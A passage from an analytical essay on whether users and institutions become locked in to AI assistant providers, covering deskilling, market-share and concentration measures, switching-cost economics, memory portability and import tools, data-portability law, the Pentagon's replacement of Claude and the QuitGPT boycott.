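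Evidence that people lose existing skills is much weaker. Liu and colleagues describe most earlier work on such deskilling as correlational or based on small samples, and Walker and colleagues found no proof that even the gains from AI last long. A convincing study would follow experienced workers for several years and test them periodically without the assistant.

### The calculator objection

People have offloaded mental work since they learned to write, and they have mostly benefited. Calculators made long division by hand nearly pointless, yet people don't feel locked in to a calculator maker such as Casio. Using AI for essays or computer code may be no different.

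For most skills, forgetting how to do something without an assistant does not tie a person to one provider. A manager who forgets how to word a polite refusal can leave ChatGPT as easily as before, because Gemini can also write one. Skill loss adds to lock-in when people lose the abilities they would need to judge, replace or leave an assistant.

Assistants are harder to judge than calculators. Every brand of calculator gives the same answer, and a rough estimate catches most typing mistakes, but assistants can give different answers to the same legal question, and checking them takes some of the knowledge the user hoped to do without. In research that Kreitmeir and Raschky cite, 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions were wrong, and users overlooked the errors 39% of the time. Today's models are far more accurate, which makes checking less necessary but also gives people less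 practice at it. A user who can't tell good legal advice from bad can't tell which assistant gives better advice, so she has little reason to switch to the better one. She could ask a second assistant to check the first, which helps unless both make the same mistake.

Society can replace an assistant's work as long as enough people can still do it. Most drivers can't repair a gearbox, for example, but they can rely on mechanics. But experts start as beginners, and in Italy novices relied on ChatGPT most. If assistants take over the tasks that beginners used to learn from, in twenty years there may be too few experts to do the work or to notice when an assistant does it badly.

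Bonabi and colleagues' data also contain some evidence against that worry. During the ban, developers with intermediate experience started using 15.2% fewer new programming languages, which suggests that ChatGPT had been helping them adopt new ones. However, the researchers counted a language as acquired once it appeared in a developer's project, even though ChatGPT could have written all the code in that language.

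Switching providers takes much less skill than giving up assistants altogether. The undergraduate who couldn't face a coding assignment without ChatGPT could presumably have finished it with Claude. Another diarist was already switching from ChatGPT to Grok when she wanted another perspective. People who have lost skills depend on having some assistant, which benefits the providers as a group, but they depend on a particular company only if its rivals are much worse or hard to move to.

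### People who never chose an assistant

People who avoid AI assistants can still depend on organisations that use them. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a large randomised experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, in which customer-service agents were given an AI assistant. The agents replied faster, and customer ratings improved most for the lowest-rated agents. Overall, customers had to ask for help again about as often as before, but customers of the best agents had to do so more often. Customers who disliked the arrangement could shop elsewhere, but they could not choose a different assistant for the agent.

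Pupils have less choice than shoppers about whether AI affects them. In a 2025 survey, more than half of American teachers of English, maths and science said they used AI for teaching tasks, according to *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools*. In one trial reviewed by Walker and colleagues, secondary teachers in Türkiye received an AI tool and used it mainly to produce teaching materials, which they barely revised. Their pupils couldn't opt out and may never have used the tool themselves. They became less motivated, although nobody had told them about the AI. Test scores didn't change overall, but they fell among pupils of the weaker teachers.

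A school or family that rejects a provider's chatbot can also lose the provider's other software. According to Deming, when people objected to Google's introduction of Gemini in classrooms, the company disabled its entire software suite, saying that AI was too integrated into its search engine to separate the two. Senator Bernie Sanders called this "extortion".

Other people's reliance can also weaken the alternatives. Bonabi and colleagues cite research that found ChatGPT's launch reduced the number of questions on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers, but not on Reddit. When programmers ask ChatGPT instead, fewer new answers are available to people who don't use it. Competition also pushes people to use language models. One of the Korean diarists, an engineering student, used to think of using them as cheating and now thinks that "you're the only one losing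 out if you don't" use them.

People can have the least choice when a government relies on an assistant, because they cannot apply for housing benefit elsewhere. Suppose a city uses an assistant to assess these applications and lets its experienced caseworkers go. An applicant who distrusts the assistant can appeal, but if the remaining staff have never assessed a case themselves, they may have to rely on the assistant to check its own decision. The city could pay to move its systems to another provider, but that would not restore the caseworkers' knowledge.

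## How concentrated the use of assistants is

About half of American adults (49%) use AI chatbots, up from a third in 2024, and roughly a quarter use them every day, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), which surveyed 5,119 people in February. The OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* (2026) estimates from web traffic that 28% of people across 37 countries visited ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude in January 2026, up from 18% a year earlier. It counts only those three sites because people who use any other chatbot almost always use one of the three as well.

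That suggests that most users rely on a few providers, as the lock-in argument requires. It is less clear how much they rely on the largest one, because recent estimates of ChatGPT's share range from 46% to 81%.

### What the market shares count

In May 2026, ChatGPT had 46.4% of the market, Gemini 27.7% and Claude 10.3%, while no other assistant reached 5%, according to Sensor Tower figures reported by Digital Today (2026). Sensor Tower (2026), which tracks apps and websites, counts the people who use each assistant in a month on a phone or on the web.

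Another tracking company, Similarweb, counts visits to websites, so someone who opens ChatGPT forty times a month counts forty times in its figures but only once in Sensor Tower's. In October 2026 ChatGPT had 56.6% of visits to the seven largest assistants, Gemini 24.7% and Claude 11.7%, according to Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026). The research firm Graphite added app sessions to web visits and estimated that ChatGPT had more than 81% of the total in September, with no rival reaching 10%, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). About nine in ten of those ChatGPT sessions were in the app. Since a session can be a single quick question, this measure gives a higher share to an app that people open often and briefly.

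*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 American users in June about which assistant they used for each of several kinds of task. It defined a person's primary assistant as the one they used for most of their tasks. This was ChatGPT for 58% of users, Gemini for 25% and Claude for 7%. Primary use is probably the most useful measure for the lock-in argument, because a person who tries Gemini once a month doesn't rely on it.

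Sensor Tower's percentages are probably shares of the sum of every assistant's users, so a person who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini counts twice. It counted 1.1 billion monthly users for ChatGPT, 662 million for Gemini and 245 million for Claude, and dividing each number by the assistant's share gives a total of about 2.4 billion. If that total counted each person once, the shares would add up to well over 100%, since many people use two assistants.

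The proportion of assistant users who use ChatGPT must therefore be higher than 46.4%. The difference can be large. Pew Research Center found that 44% of American adults use ChatGPT and 49% use any chatbot, so about 90% of chatbot users use ChatGPT. But ChatGPT accounts for only 38% of the total if one adds up the users of all seven chatbots in the survey, which counts people once for each chatbot they use.

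Counts of web visits also miss much of the use of assistants built into other products. When Ipsos (2026) polled American adults in March, 11% had used Microsoft Copilot in the past week, more than had used Claude or Grok. Yet Copilot gets only 0.7% of web visits in Momentic's ranking, because most people use it inside Windows, Microsoft's browser or its office software. The ranking leaves out Meta AI, since people mostly use it inside WhatsApp and Meta's other apps.

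### The concentration index

Economists often summarise market shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market split equally among ten firms scores 1,000. Squaring gives large firms most of the weight, so many tiny competitors hardly lower the score.

In Sensor Tower's figures, the three largest shares add 2,153, 767 and 106 points to the index, for a total of 3,026. The remaining 15.6% of the market can add only about 75 points, because no other assistant has as much as 5%. The index is therefore between about 3,000 and 3,100. Under the 2023 merger guidelines of the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800. The threshold in their 2010 guidelines was 2,500, which this market would also exceed.

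The other measures give even higher scores:

| What is counted | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | Index | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly users, worldwide, May 2026 | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% | 3,000–3,100 | Digital Today |
| Web visits, worldwide, October 2026 | 56.6% | 24.7% | 11.7% | about 3,970 | Momentic |
| Primary assistant, US users, June 2026 | 58.2% | 25.4% | 7.0% | about 4,100 | Zou |
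| Web and app sessions, September 2026 | over 81% | under 10% | under 10% | over 6,500 | EconoTimes |

The business market is split more evenly. In *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap*, Nolan (2026) cites a survey by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, that gave Anthropic about a third of this market, OpenAI 25% and Google about 20%. Those three shares alone produce an index of about 2,100, so the business market still counts as highly concentrated.

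Regulators use the thresholds to decide which mergers to examine more closely. High concentration is not itself illegal, and it doesn't show that customers are stuck. The score also depends on which products are counted as part of the market. According to Salience (2026), a marketing agency that summarised Similarweb's annual report, chatbots had 655 million web visitors a month and search engines had 3.3 billion, and 95% of ChatGPT users still used Google. If search engines compete with assistants to answer the same questions, the market is much larger and OpenAI's share of it is much smaller. But Google owns the largest search engine as well as the second-largest assistant, so the wider market would hardly be less concentrated.

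### Trying a second assistant and relying on it

A person who uses two assistants can compare their answers and has an alternative if one provider changes its model. How many people do this depends a lot on what counts as use. Four in five of Zou's respondents had tried a second assistant, but only about 43% divided their tasks between assistants, meaning that they named a different main assistant for at least two of the six kinds of task. Most of the others presumably used one assistant for everything.

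Coding accounts for some of the splitting of tasks between assistants. Although Claude's overall share was small, it was the main assistant for 33% of coding tasks, close to ChatGPT's 39%. People whose primary assistant was Claude were the most likely to split their tasks (51%), and those whose primary assistant was Gemini were the least likely (38%).

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026), a smaller survey, seems to show far more competition, with only 17.6% of its 170 respondents relying on a single platform. It concluded that people treat assistants as interchangeable and can switch with almost no difficulty. Its respondents came from technology forums and professional networks, which helps explain why 28% were software developers and about 80% used AI chat daily. The survey counted every assistant that a person had actively used in the past six months, so its result is comparable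 to Zou's four in five, and the two nearly agree. Neither figure shows that switching is easy, because someone can try three assistants in six months and still keep years of conversations in one of them.

*Gen AI Chatbots* (Blacker, 2026) reports a much lower figure from the app-tracking company Apptopia, with about 20% of AI users using two or more of the apps. That figure doesn't count people who have ChatGPT on their phone and use Gemini in a browser. For the web, Salience puts ChatGPT's users at 494 million, Gemini's at 310 million and Claude's at 86 million. Only 29 million people visit all three, which is a third of Claude's users and 6% of ChatGPT's.

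Zou's 43% is probably too high for the general public. She recruited respondents through Prolific, a paid survey website, and weighted the answers to match American AI users by age and education, but 77% had used Gemini in the past month and 34% had used Claude. In Pew Research Center's survey, only about half of chatbot users had ever used Gemini and one in eight had ever used Claude. Claude grew quickly in the four months between the surveys, but the difference is probably too large for growth alone to explain. So a majority of users, perhaps a large one, seem to take everything to one assistant, which makes them the least likely to notice if its answers lean one way.

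### ChatGPT's falling share

ChatGPT's lead has shrunk considerably. Sensor Tower put its share at 65.3% in December 2024, 52.8% a year later and 46.4% in May 2026 (Digital Applied, 2026). Its share of web visits fell from 76.5% in February 2025 to 53.7% in May 2026, then recovered slightly.

ChatGPT had fewer than 400 million weekly users in January 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025), and OpenAI reported roughly three times as many, 1.2 billion, in September 2026. Its website has received between 5.35 and 6.17 billion visits every month since July 2025. Gemini and Claude gained share mostly because their traffic grew while ChatGPT's stayed level.

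Rivals could have gained share without persuading anyone to leave ChatGPT, because a rival's share also rises when it attracts newcomers or when a ChatGPT user starts asking it some extra questions. ChatGPT's falling share therefore shows that people use alternatives, but it is weak evidence about how easily an established user can leave. The boycott of ChatGPT in March 2026 is a better test.

The top three assistants' combined share of visits has barely changed. In February 2025 ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini had 94% of visits to the seven assistants that Momentic tracks. In October 2026 the top three had 93%, with Claude in DeepSeek's place. The concentration index for these visits still fell, from about 6,040 to 3,970, because visits were spread more evenly among the top three.

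The group's membership is less secure than its combined share. DeepSeek, a Chinese assistant, had 12.1% of visits just after its breakthrough in early 2025 and 4.2% by that October. Perplexity has lost 60% of its visits in a year. Claude's share of visits rose from 1.4% to 11.7% in twenty months. Grok's share of daily app users rose from 1.6% to 15.2% in the year to January 2026, according to Apptopia, though it had only 3.5% of web visits that month. With positions changing this fast, the market doesn't look locked in to any one provider, though it could still be locked in to a handful of them.

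### What lies beneath the app

Market shares for assistants don't show who supplies the underlying models. Microsoft built Copilot on OpenAI's models, and Perplexity offers its subscribers models from several of its rivals. Someone who switches from ChatGPT to either of them may still be using much the same model.

Models run in data centres, and few companies can afford enough of them. Anthropic rents computing power from Amazon and Google, which have both invested in Anthropic, although Google's Gemini competes with Claude. Even fewer companies supply the chips. Nvidia designs most of the chips AI companies use, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them, along with Google's own AI chips. A war or an earthquake in Taiwan could therefore disrupt the chip supply of nearly every large provider at once.

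Suppliers of chips and data centres contribute to lock-in by making it harder to replace the current assistant providers. A new company that wanted to offer an alternative assistant would need both chips and data centres, often from firms that already own or fund a competitor. Unlike the providers, these suppliers have little leverage over what people believe. Nvidia, for example, can't make ChatGPT more conservative or less willing to discuss divorce.

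Phones and search engines influence which assistant people encounter first. Google controls Android, the most widely used phone system, and PYMNTS's *The First Chatbot Consumers Try May Be the One They Stick With* predicts that Gemini's use will rise as it replaces the older Google Assistant, without requiring users to change their habits. Huang (2026), in *State of AI 2026*, also credits Android with helping Gemini grow. ChatGPT has no phone system or search engine of comparable size behind it. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT’s market share decline marks AI’s shift from models to distribution* (2026) argues that rivals with their own search engines, office software and shops can reach people in ways OpenAI can't match at scale.

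Google's AI may already reach more people through search than any chatbot does. Six in ten American adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results, according to Pew Research Center, while 44% use ChatGPT. The market shares above exclude these summaries. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) found that use of the summaries kept climbing, while Google's AI Mode, which people have to choose, levelled off after fast early growth. People seem more willing to accept AI in a tool they already use than to adopt a new tool.

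But making an assistant the default doesn't guarantee that people will rely on it. Meta put its assistant inside apps that billions of people already had, and only 0.6% of Zou's respondents made it their primary assistant. Copilot comes with Windows, and 4% chose it as their primary assistant. ChatGPT became the most popular assistant without either advantage. Defaults probably influence who tries an assistant more than who depends on it, although Gemini may turn out to be the exception.

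### China and other countries

"Worldwide" market shares mostly describe the world outside China. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't offer their assistants in mainland China, where people use domestic ones such as ByteDance's Doubao, Alibaba's Qwen and Baidu's Ernie. Momentic's ranking excludes all three, although Doubao is larger in China than any of the seven assistants it includes. Among those seven, DeepSeek had 73.2% of Chinese visits in September 2026 and ChatGPT had 17.7%. The 73.2% therefore overstates DeepSeek's share of the Chinese market, and it doesn't show whether that market is more or less concentrated than the American one.

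Chinese users depend on different companies from users elsewhere, and the leading assistant also varies among other countries. DeepSeek gets 32.1% of visits in Russia, Gemini narrowly leads ChatGPT in Italy, and ChatGPT gets 68.2% in the United Kingdom. If societies become locked in, they won't all be locked in to the same providers. That would make it harder for one company to shape opinion everywhere, but it would do little to protect a country where nearly everyone used the same two providers.

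### Open-weight models as a way out

Open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves, are a realistic alternative to lock-in only if they are good enough. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, and the survey by Awan and colleagues found no significant difference in satisfaction between its users and those of ChatGPT or Claude. However, only 58 respondents used DeepSeek, and they had chosen it themselves, so the survey can't show that other people would like it as much.

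Still, DeepSeek had only 3.5% of web visits in October, according to Momentic. That share would probably be larger if quality were the main reason people stay with the large providers. Convenience, habit, familiar brands and distrust of a Chinese company may explain more of the difference in popularity than answer quality does.

Open weights would completely solve one of Rae's problems, because nobody can retire a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. OpenAI could withdraw GPT-4o because it never released the model's weights. An organisation that runs its own copy of a model can also write the system prompt, keep its conversations private and train the model further if it dislikes the answers.

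Most people can't run the best open models at home, though, because these need far more memory than an ordinary computer has. They would have to use a provider that hosts the model, with its own system prompt and its own store of their conversations, as people who use DeepSeek's website already do. But several companies can host the same open model, so if one raises its prices or starts inserting advertisements, users can find the model elsewhere. This is impossible when only the developer and its partners can offer a model.

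The owner of a downloaded model can keep it forever, but will probably want a better one within a year or two. Almost no hospital or school could afford to train a successor, so these users still depend on a few developers continuing to publish models. The strongest of these developers are Chinese, so a government that distrusts Chinese models has fewer to choose from. A downloaded model also has the values and refusals its developer trained into it, and most users don't have the skill to change them.

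For now, open-weight models are a better alternative to the large providers for a bank or a ministry than for a person with a phone. Large customers can benefit without leaving, since a provider that knows they could leave has a reason to treat them well. Ordinary users get less protection from this, because few of them would know which model to ask for or where to find it.

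## What it costs to switch provider

A provider has reason to take a customer's threat to leave seriously only if the customer could act on it. Opening an account with another assistant takes a minute and is usually free. Switching is hard because the new assistant lacks things the customer had with the old one, such as years of saved conversations or connections to a company's own software. Economists can use the theory of switching costs to work out how much worse a provider could make its service before people left.

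### When a user stays

Let vA be the value of a user's present assistant to her over the next year, after she has paid for it, and let vB be the value of the best rival. Moving to the rival costs her s. Now suppose that her provider makes its service worse by an amount d. She gets vA − d if she stays and vB − s if she moves, so she stays as long as

d ≤ (vA − vB) + s

A florist might value her current assistant at $300 a year and a rival at $260. She would need several evenings to teach the rival about her suppliers, her prices and the tone she likes in emails to brides, and she would pay $80 to avoid that. Her provider can therefore make its service up to $120 a year worse before she leaves. Of that $120, $80 comes from switching costs and $40 from the provider's better product, which isn't lock-in.

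The provider could take the whole $120 as a price rise of $10 a month. But d can include anything the florist dislikes, as long as she could say what she would pay to avoid it. If she would pay $60 a year to avoid new advertising and $30 to stop the model lecturing her about roses flown in from Kenya, d is $90 and she stays. A further price rise of $3 a month brings d to $126, and she switches. A change in the model's values that she never notices adds nothing to d, even if she would have objected strongly to it.

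Now suppose the rival improves until it is worth $340 to her. She prefers it by $40 but stays because moving still costs $80, which is an example of user lock-in. Her provider could make its service $40 worse without losing her. If its service stayed the same, the rival would have to be worth more than $380 to her before she left.

She pays s only once, so it matters less to someone who looks further ahead. Spread over three years, $80 is about $27 a year, and in the original example her provider could then take only $67 a year. But many people will put off a tedious evening's work even when the benefit would be worth several times the effort.

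Providers also lose money if they raise prices too far. Suppose a provider has 1,000 customers who each bring in $100 a year. Half would accept a price rise of $120, and the other half would accept only $40. A rise of $40 keeps everyone and brings in $140,000, while a rise of $120 drives half of them away and brings in $110,000. The smaller rise brings in more, so customers who could easily leave protect those who couldn't. That protection disappears if the provider can charge each group the most it would accept, which would bring in $180,000. A supermarket would struggle to do that, but a company whose product talks to each customer separately and remembers what they said would find it easier, whether it varied the price or the amount of advertising.

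*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* credits Klemperer (1995) with the point that switching costs give a firm market power over customers who have already joined, and Farrell and Shapiro (1988) with the "invest then harvest" pattern, in which later profit from customers funds generous terms at the start. A firm that expects to make an extra $80 from each captive customer can spend up to $80 to win one, so firms competing fiercely for new customers may return much of the overcharge in advance, as free service or discounts. Switching costs therefore don't always leave customers poorer. But a free year of ChatGPT is poor compensation for a later slant in its answers, because users didn't foresee the slant and it may affect people who never used ChatGPT.

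In Farrell and Shapiro's model, the firm with captive customers often does best by keeping its price high and leaving new customers to its rival. A large provider can therefore lose market share *because* its customers find it hard to leave. This doesn't explain ChatGPT's falling share especially well, since most people still use it free, but it is another reason not to take a falling share as proof that leaving is easy.

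### Five kinds of cost

The most obvious loss is saved memory and chat history. If a florist switches, her new assistant has no record of her nut allergy or her quarrel with her landlord, and she may want to look up an answer the old one gave her in March.

Some of the difficulty of switching comes from learned habits, which are harder to see. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown researcher and former Pentagon official, worries about what happens when people change models. Each model fails in its own way, and regular users learn by trial and error which requests it handles badly and which answers need a second look. After a switch, they keep checking for the old model's mistakes while the new one makes different ones. They may therefore miss errors, and heavy users, who know the old model's weaknesses best, have the most to relearn.

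Attachment is the cost that money does least to cover. Rae moved her conversations and still lost much of what she valued in Barry.

Shared workflows make each person's choice of provider depend on the others' choices. If eight colleagues have built shared prompts and automated tasks on one assistant, anyone who switches alone loses them all, even if all eight would prefer another provider. They could switch together, but somebody would have to organise it.

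Software integrations are usually the most expensive part of switching provider for an organisation. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* points out that an application built around one model's quirks can be expensive to move to another. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* argues that code is portable. Both claims can be true, because a programmer can point the same code at a different model in minutes, then spend weeks finding out which of the code's instructions the new model handles incorrectly.

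For organisations, lock-in can also make the product less safe. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* presents a mathematical model in which a customer can monitor an AI system for harm after adopting it. Monitoring is worthwhile only if the customer can act on the evidence, for example by leaving or winning compensation. Higher switching costs therefore lead to less monitoring, and the supplier, expecting this, spends less on preventing harm. In a worked example, cutting the switching cost from 9 units to 1 lowers the probability of harm from 37% to 27%, and adding strong independent audits lowers it to zero. The units are arbitrary, so the example shows the direction of the effect, not its size. It suggests that easy exit alone may be a fairly weak safeguard.

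### Does memory give the provider power?

Writing about lock-in focuses mostly on memory. Brcic (2025), in *The Memory Wars*, calls it the most potent lock-in mechanism yet created. He proposes that an assistant becomes more useful as it remembers more about a single user, whereas a telephone network becomes more useful to each customer as other people join. He also proposes that the assistant's value grows faster than its memory. Eventually, he argues, switching would feel like a "cognitive amputation".

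Brcic's claim about growth is doubtful. It is borrowed from laws about networks, in which value rises with the number of possible connections, so going from ten telephones to twenty raises the number of possible pairs from 45 to 190. Memories can combine too, but they also repeat each other and go out of date. The florist's AI assistant becomes much more useful when it learns that most of her customers are churches, but a thousandth conversation about ribbon adds very little. If most of what is useful fits on a page of notes, she can take that page to another provider.

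As evidence, Brcic reports that for his more complex tasks he preferred the assistant he had the longest history with. He accepts that the value of memory still needs measuring, and suggests measuring the productivity people lose when they move, how long they take to do equally well on a new service, their attachment, and how many users stay when a service has memory and when it doesn't.

Dorri and Zwick argue that a provider can gain power from holding a record of past conversations that the customer lacks. Suppose a customer disputes a subscription charge and the company produces conversations from two years ago, of which she has no record. The company can choose which parts to bring up. It can have this advantage even after she switches provider, because it may still hold the conversations. They expect the advantage to matter most in long, intimate relationships, and less where people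 can see and delete what a system remembers. They offer these claims as propositions for others to test.

The size of s for memory is a guess, because the available measurements are all indirect. Teenagers copied old chats into new accounts, which shows that some people will make an effort to keep their history with a chatbot. Intense users of Character.AI were more likely to still be using it a year later, but they may just have liked it more. A proper test would turn memory off for a random half of an assistant's users, offer everyone a good rival six months later, and compare how many in each group switched. Any large provider could run the first part of this test on its own users, but no one has published such a result.

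### What the import tools move

On 2 March 2026 Anthropic gave free users of Claude a memory that carries over between conversations, which ChatGPT's free users already had. Anthropic also made it easier to copy and paste history from other assistants, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Tries to Win Users From ChatGPT With Memory Feature* (2026). Google introduced import tools for Gemini the same month. Both companies were making it easier to leave a rival, as the theory predicts for firms that still have customers to win.

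Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* describes two methods. To move memories, a user copies a prompt from Gemini into the old assistant, then copies the answer back. The old assistant writes this summary, and its provider has little reason to make it good. To move whole conversations, the user requests an export from ChatGPT or Claude and uploads it to Gemini as a compressed file of up to five gigabytes. The process can take a day, after which the user can continue old chats in Gemini.

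For the florist, this might cut the cost of moving from $80 to $20, and her provider could then make its service only $60 worse before she left. But the tools can move only text, not the old model's manner, her knowledge of which answers to distrust, or a colleague's half of a shared workflow. Gemini's tool also excludes work and school accounts and anyone under 18, so it doesn't help the organisations that face the highest costs or the teenagers who copied their chats by hand.

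When a user imports her chat history to a new provider, the old provider keeps its copy unless she deletes it. Google can also use imported chats to train its models. Someone who switches to escape the power one provider has from holding her history may therefore give a second provider the same power.

### Portability law

As of April 2026, Google didn't offer the import tool in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, although people in the EU and the UK have had a legal right to data portability since 2018. Article 20 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people obtain the personal data they have given a company, in a machine-readable format, and take it to another company. They can also have the first company send it directly where technically feasible. The right covers data that is processed automatically on the basis of consent or a contract.

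The right to data portability in Article 20 of the GDPR probably covers a user's own prompts. It probably doesn't cover the assistant's inferences about her, because EU guidance excludes data that a company has inferred. She can ask to see those inferences under a separate right of access, but that right doesn't guarantee a file that another service could read. The GDPR also doesn't require a new provider to accept her data, so it doesn't oblige Google to offer Europeans an import tool.

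Two newer EU laws are stricter but narrower. The Digital Markets Act requires continuous, real-time portability, but only from services the European Commission has designated as gatekeepers' core platforms. The Data Act requires cloud computing suppliers to help customers switch and ends switching charges from January 2027. The Data Act's rules could matter more to a hospital that gets its model through a cloud company than to someone using an app on her phone.

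The UK kept the Article 20 right when it left the EU. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also lets ministers require firms to share a customer's data at the customer's request, but ministers must first create a scheme for each sector.

The United States has no general federal right to portability. California's privacy law entitles residents to a portable copy of their personal information, and the state's attorney general has interpreted the law's right of access to include inferences a company makes about them. Virginia's right to a portable copy covers only data that the consumer provided. A 2025 Utah law went further by requiring social networks to let people take their posts and connections to a competitor, but as passed it didn't cover AI assistants.

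These laws address the part of switching that import tools have already made fairly easy. They would matter more if a provider stopped offering exports, since a rival's import tool is useless without exported data.

### The Pentagon leaves Claude

In early 2026 the American government tested, on a large scale, how hard it is to leave an AI provider. Anthropic had become the first AI company cleared for the Pentagon's classified networks in late 2024, and it announced a $200 million defence contract in July 2025. According to Fortune (2026), its model Claude was the only one authorised in classified settings until the company's dispute with the government.

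Anthropic's contract prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the chronology from a later court opinion. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. Amodei refused on the 26th.

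The Pentagon and Anthropic could both withstand a break, though not equally well. Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) reported that the contract was a small part of Anthropic's $14 billion in annual revenue, and that an official admitted rival models were "just behind" for specialised government work. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said its leaders had a "whoa moment" when they realised how much they depended on one supplier, according to Fortune.

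On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon contract within hours. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and on 6 March his department ordered its removal within 180 days.

Some civilian agencies switched almost at once. The State, Treasury and Health departments told staff on 2 March to stop using Claude, according to Reuters' *State Department switches to OpenAI as US agencies start phasing out Anthropic* (2026). The State Department moved its internal chatbot to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and gave staff until 6 March to move the custom tools they had built on Claude. The replacement was less up to date, with training data that ended in May 2024, thirteen months earlier than Claude's, according to Defense One (2026).

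The military had much more to undo. A Reuters report carried by WDEZ on 19 March described staff who were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still building automated tasks on Claude. Developers stood to lose agents they had built to sift large amounts of data, and some people went back to doing Claude's tasks by hand in Excel. Palantir, a defence software company, had used Anthropic's coding tool to build parts of Maven, its system for intelligence analysis and targeting, and would have to rebuild them. One contractor's chief executive said that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

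*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported Michael's estimate that about 90% of the department's classified AI work had moved off Anthropic by 10 September, with Maven finished months before. That was 188 days after the order to remove Anthropic, so the department narrowly missed its deadline. In October, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

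Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic and Sankar's company sells to the Pentagon, so both had reason to call the move a success. Michael said that soldiers liked the newer ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster. In March, most of the users who spoke to Reuters had thought Claude was better, and one contractor complained that Grok gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Newer models were released in between, so both accounts could be accurate. They also show how hard it is to separate s from vA − vB, because an official who delays switching may be avoiding the trouble of moving or may already have the better tool.

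### How the dispute ended

The dispute ended in two differing court rulings. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, suspended the government-wide ban. The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, then restored Anthropic to its earlier status (GSA, 2026). *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that by June agencies were asking for Anthropic's newer Mythos model, and the White House had given them no guidance on whether they could use it.

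Lin struck down the blacklisting on 27 August. Her ruling allows the Pentagon to stop buying Claude, but not to order other agencies to cut ties or bar military contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations. Lin's ruling remained in effect, according to *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (ABC News, 2026).

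On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 20 November, Morse still thought the court was likely to agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). For now, civilian agencies may use Claude, and the Pentagon does not.

The case is limited as a test of lock-in because the people who left had orders to leave. Lin found that the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising it, and a customer with that motive may accept burdens that an ordinary company would not. The case therefore shows how long a determined customer needs to leave, but not how bad a provider would have to become before a hospital or a bank chose to do the same.

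### The QuitGPT boycott

No one ordered consumers to switch, but when OpenAI announced its contract, people on social media called on others to delete ChatGPT. An Instagram account called quitGPT gained about 10,000 followers, and a Reddit post urging people to cancel got 30,000 upvotes, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*. Some also objected to a $25 million donation that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had made to a group supporting Trump. ChatGPT had not become worse, so in the condition above, d was the amount users would have paid to avoid supporting the company.

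Sensor Tower (2026) found that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% on Saturday 28 February from the day before. From then until 3 March, daily uninstalls averaged three times their level over the previous month. Claude became the most downloaded app in the country.

These figures are large partly because few people delete ChatGPT on a normal day. Sensor Tower's percentages don't show how many people left or who reinstalled the app in April, and deleting the app doesn't close an account or stop anyone using the website. ContentGrip's *ChatGPT uninstalls spike after OpenAI’s defense partnership sparks backlash* put ChatGPT at 250.5 million daily mobile users worldwide despite the backlash, and ChatGPT's monthly web visits stayed within their usual range all spring.

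Claude kept growing, and by October its share of web visits was far higher than a year earlier. Some of that growth presumably began with the boycott. But Claude was already growing quickly before then, especially among programmers, and many of its new users probably kept using ChatGPT as well.

The boycott may have affected the contract more than it affected ChatGPT's popularity. Scientific American reported that OpenAI first accepted the Pentagon's demand for flexibility, then hurriedly added limits on surveillance after a backlash from the public and its own staff. Axios reported instead that the Pentagon had agreed from the start to limits similar to Anthropic's. If Scientific American is right, OpenAI changed its terms within days because of a protest that most of its users ignored.

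### Leaving quickly and leaving for good

Switching provider takes longer the more a user has built around the model. A ChatGPT user could switch to Claude in an evening, while the State Department needed a few days and the Pentagon more than six months. The State Department moved quickly despite its size because its chatbot was a fairly simple program with a model behind it. A self-employed programmer who has connected Claude to all her clients' systems might well take longer.

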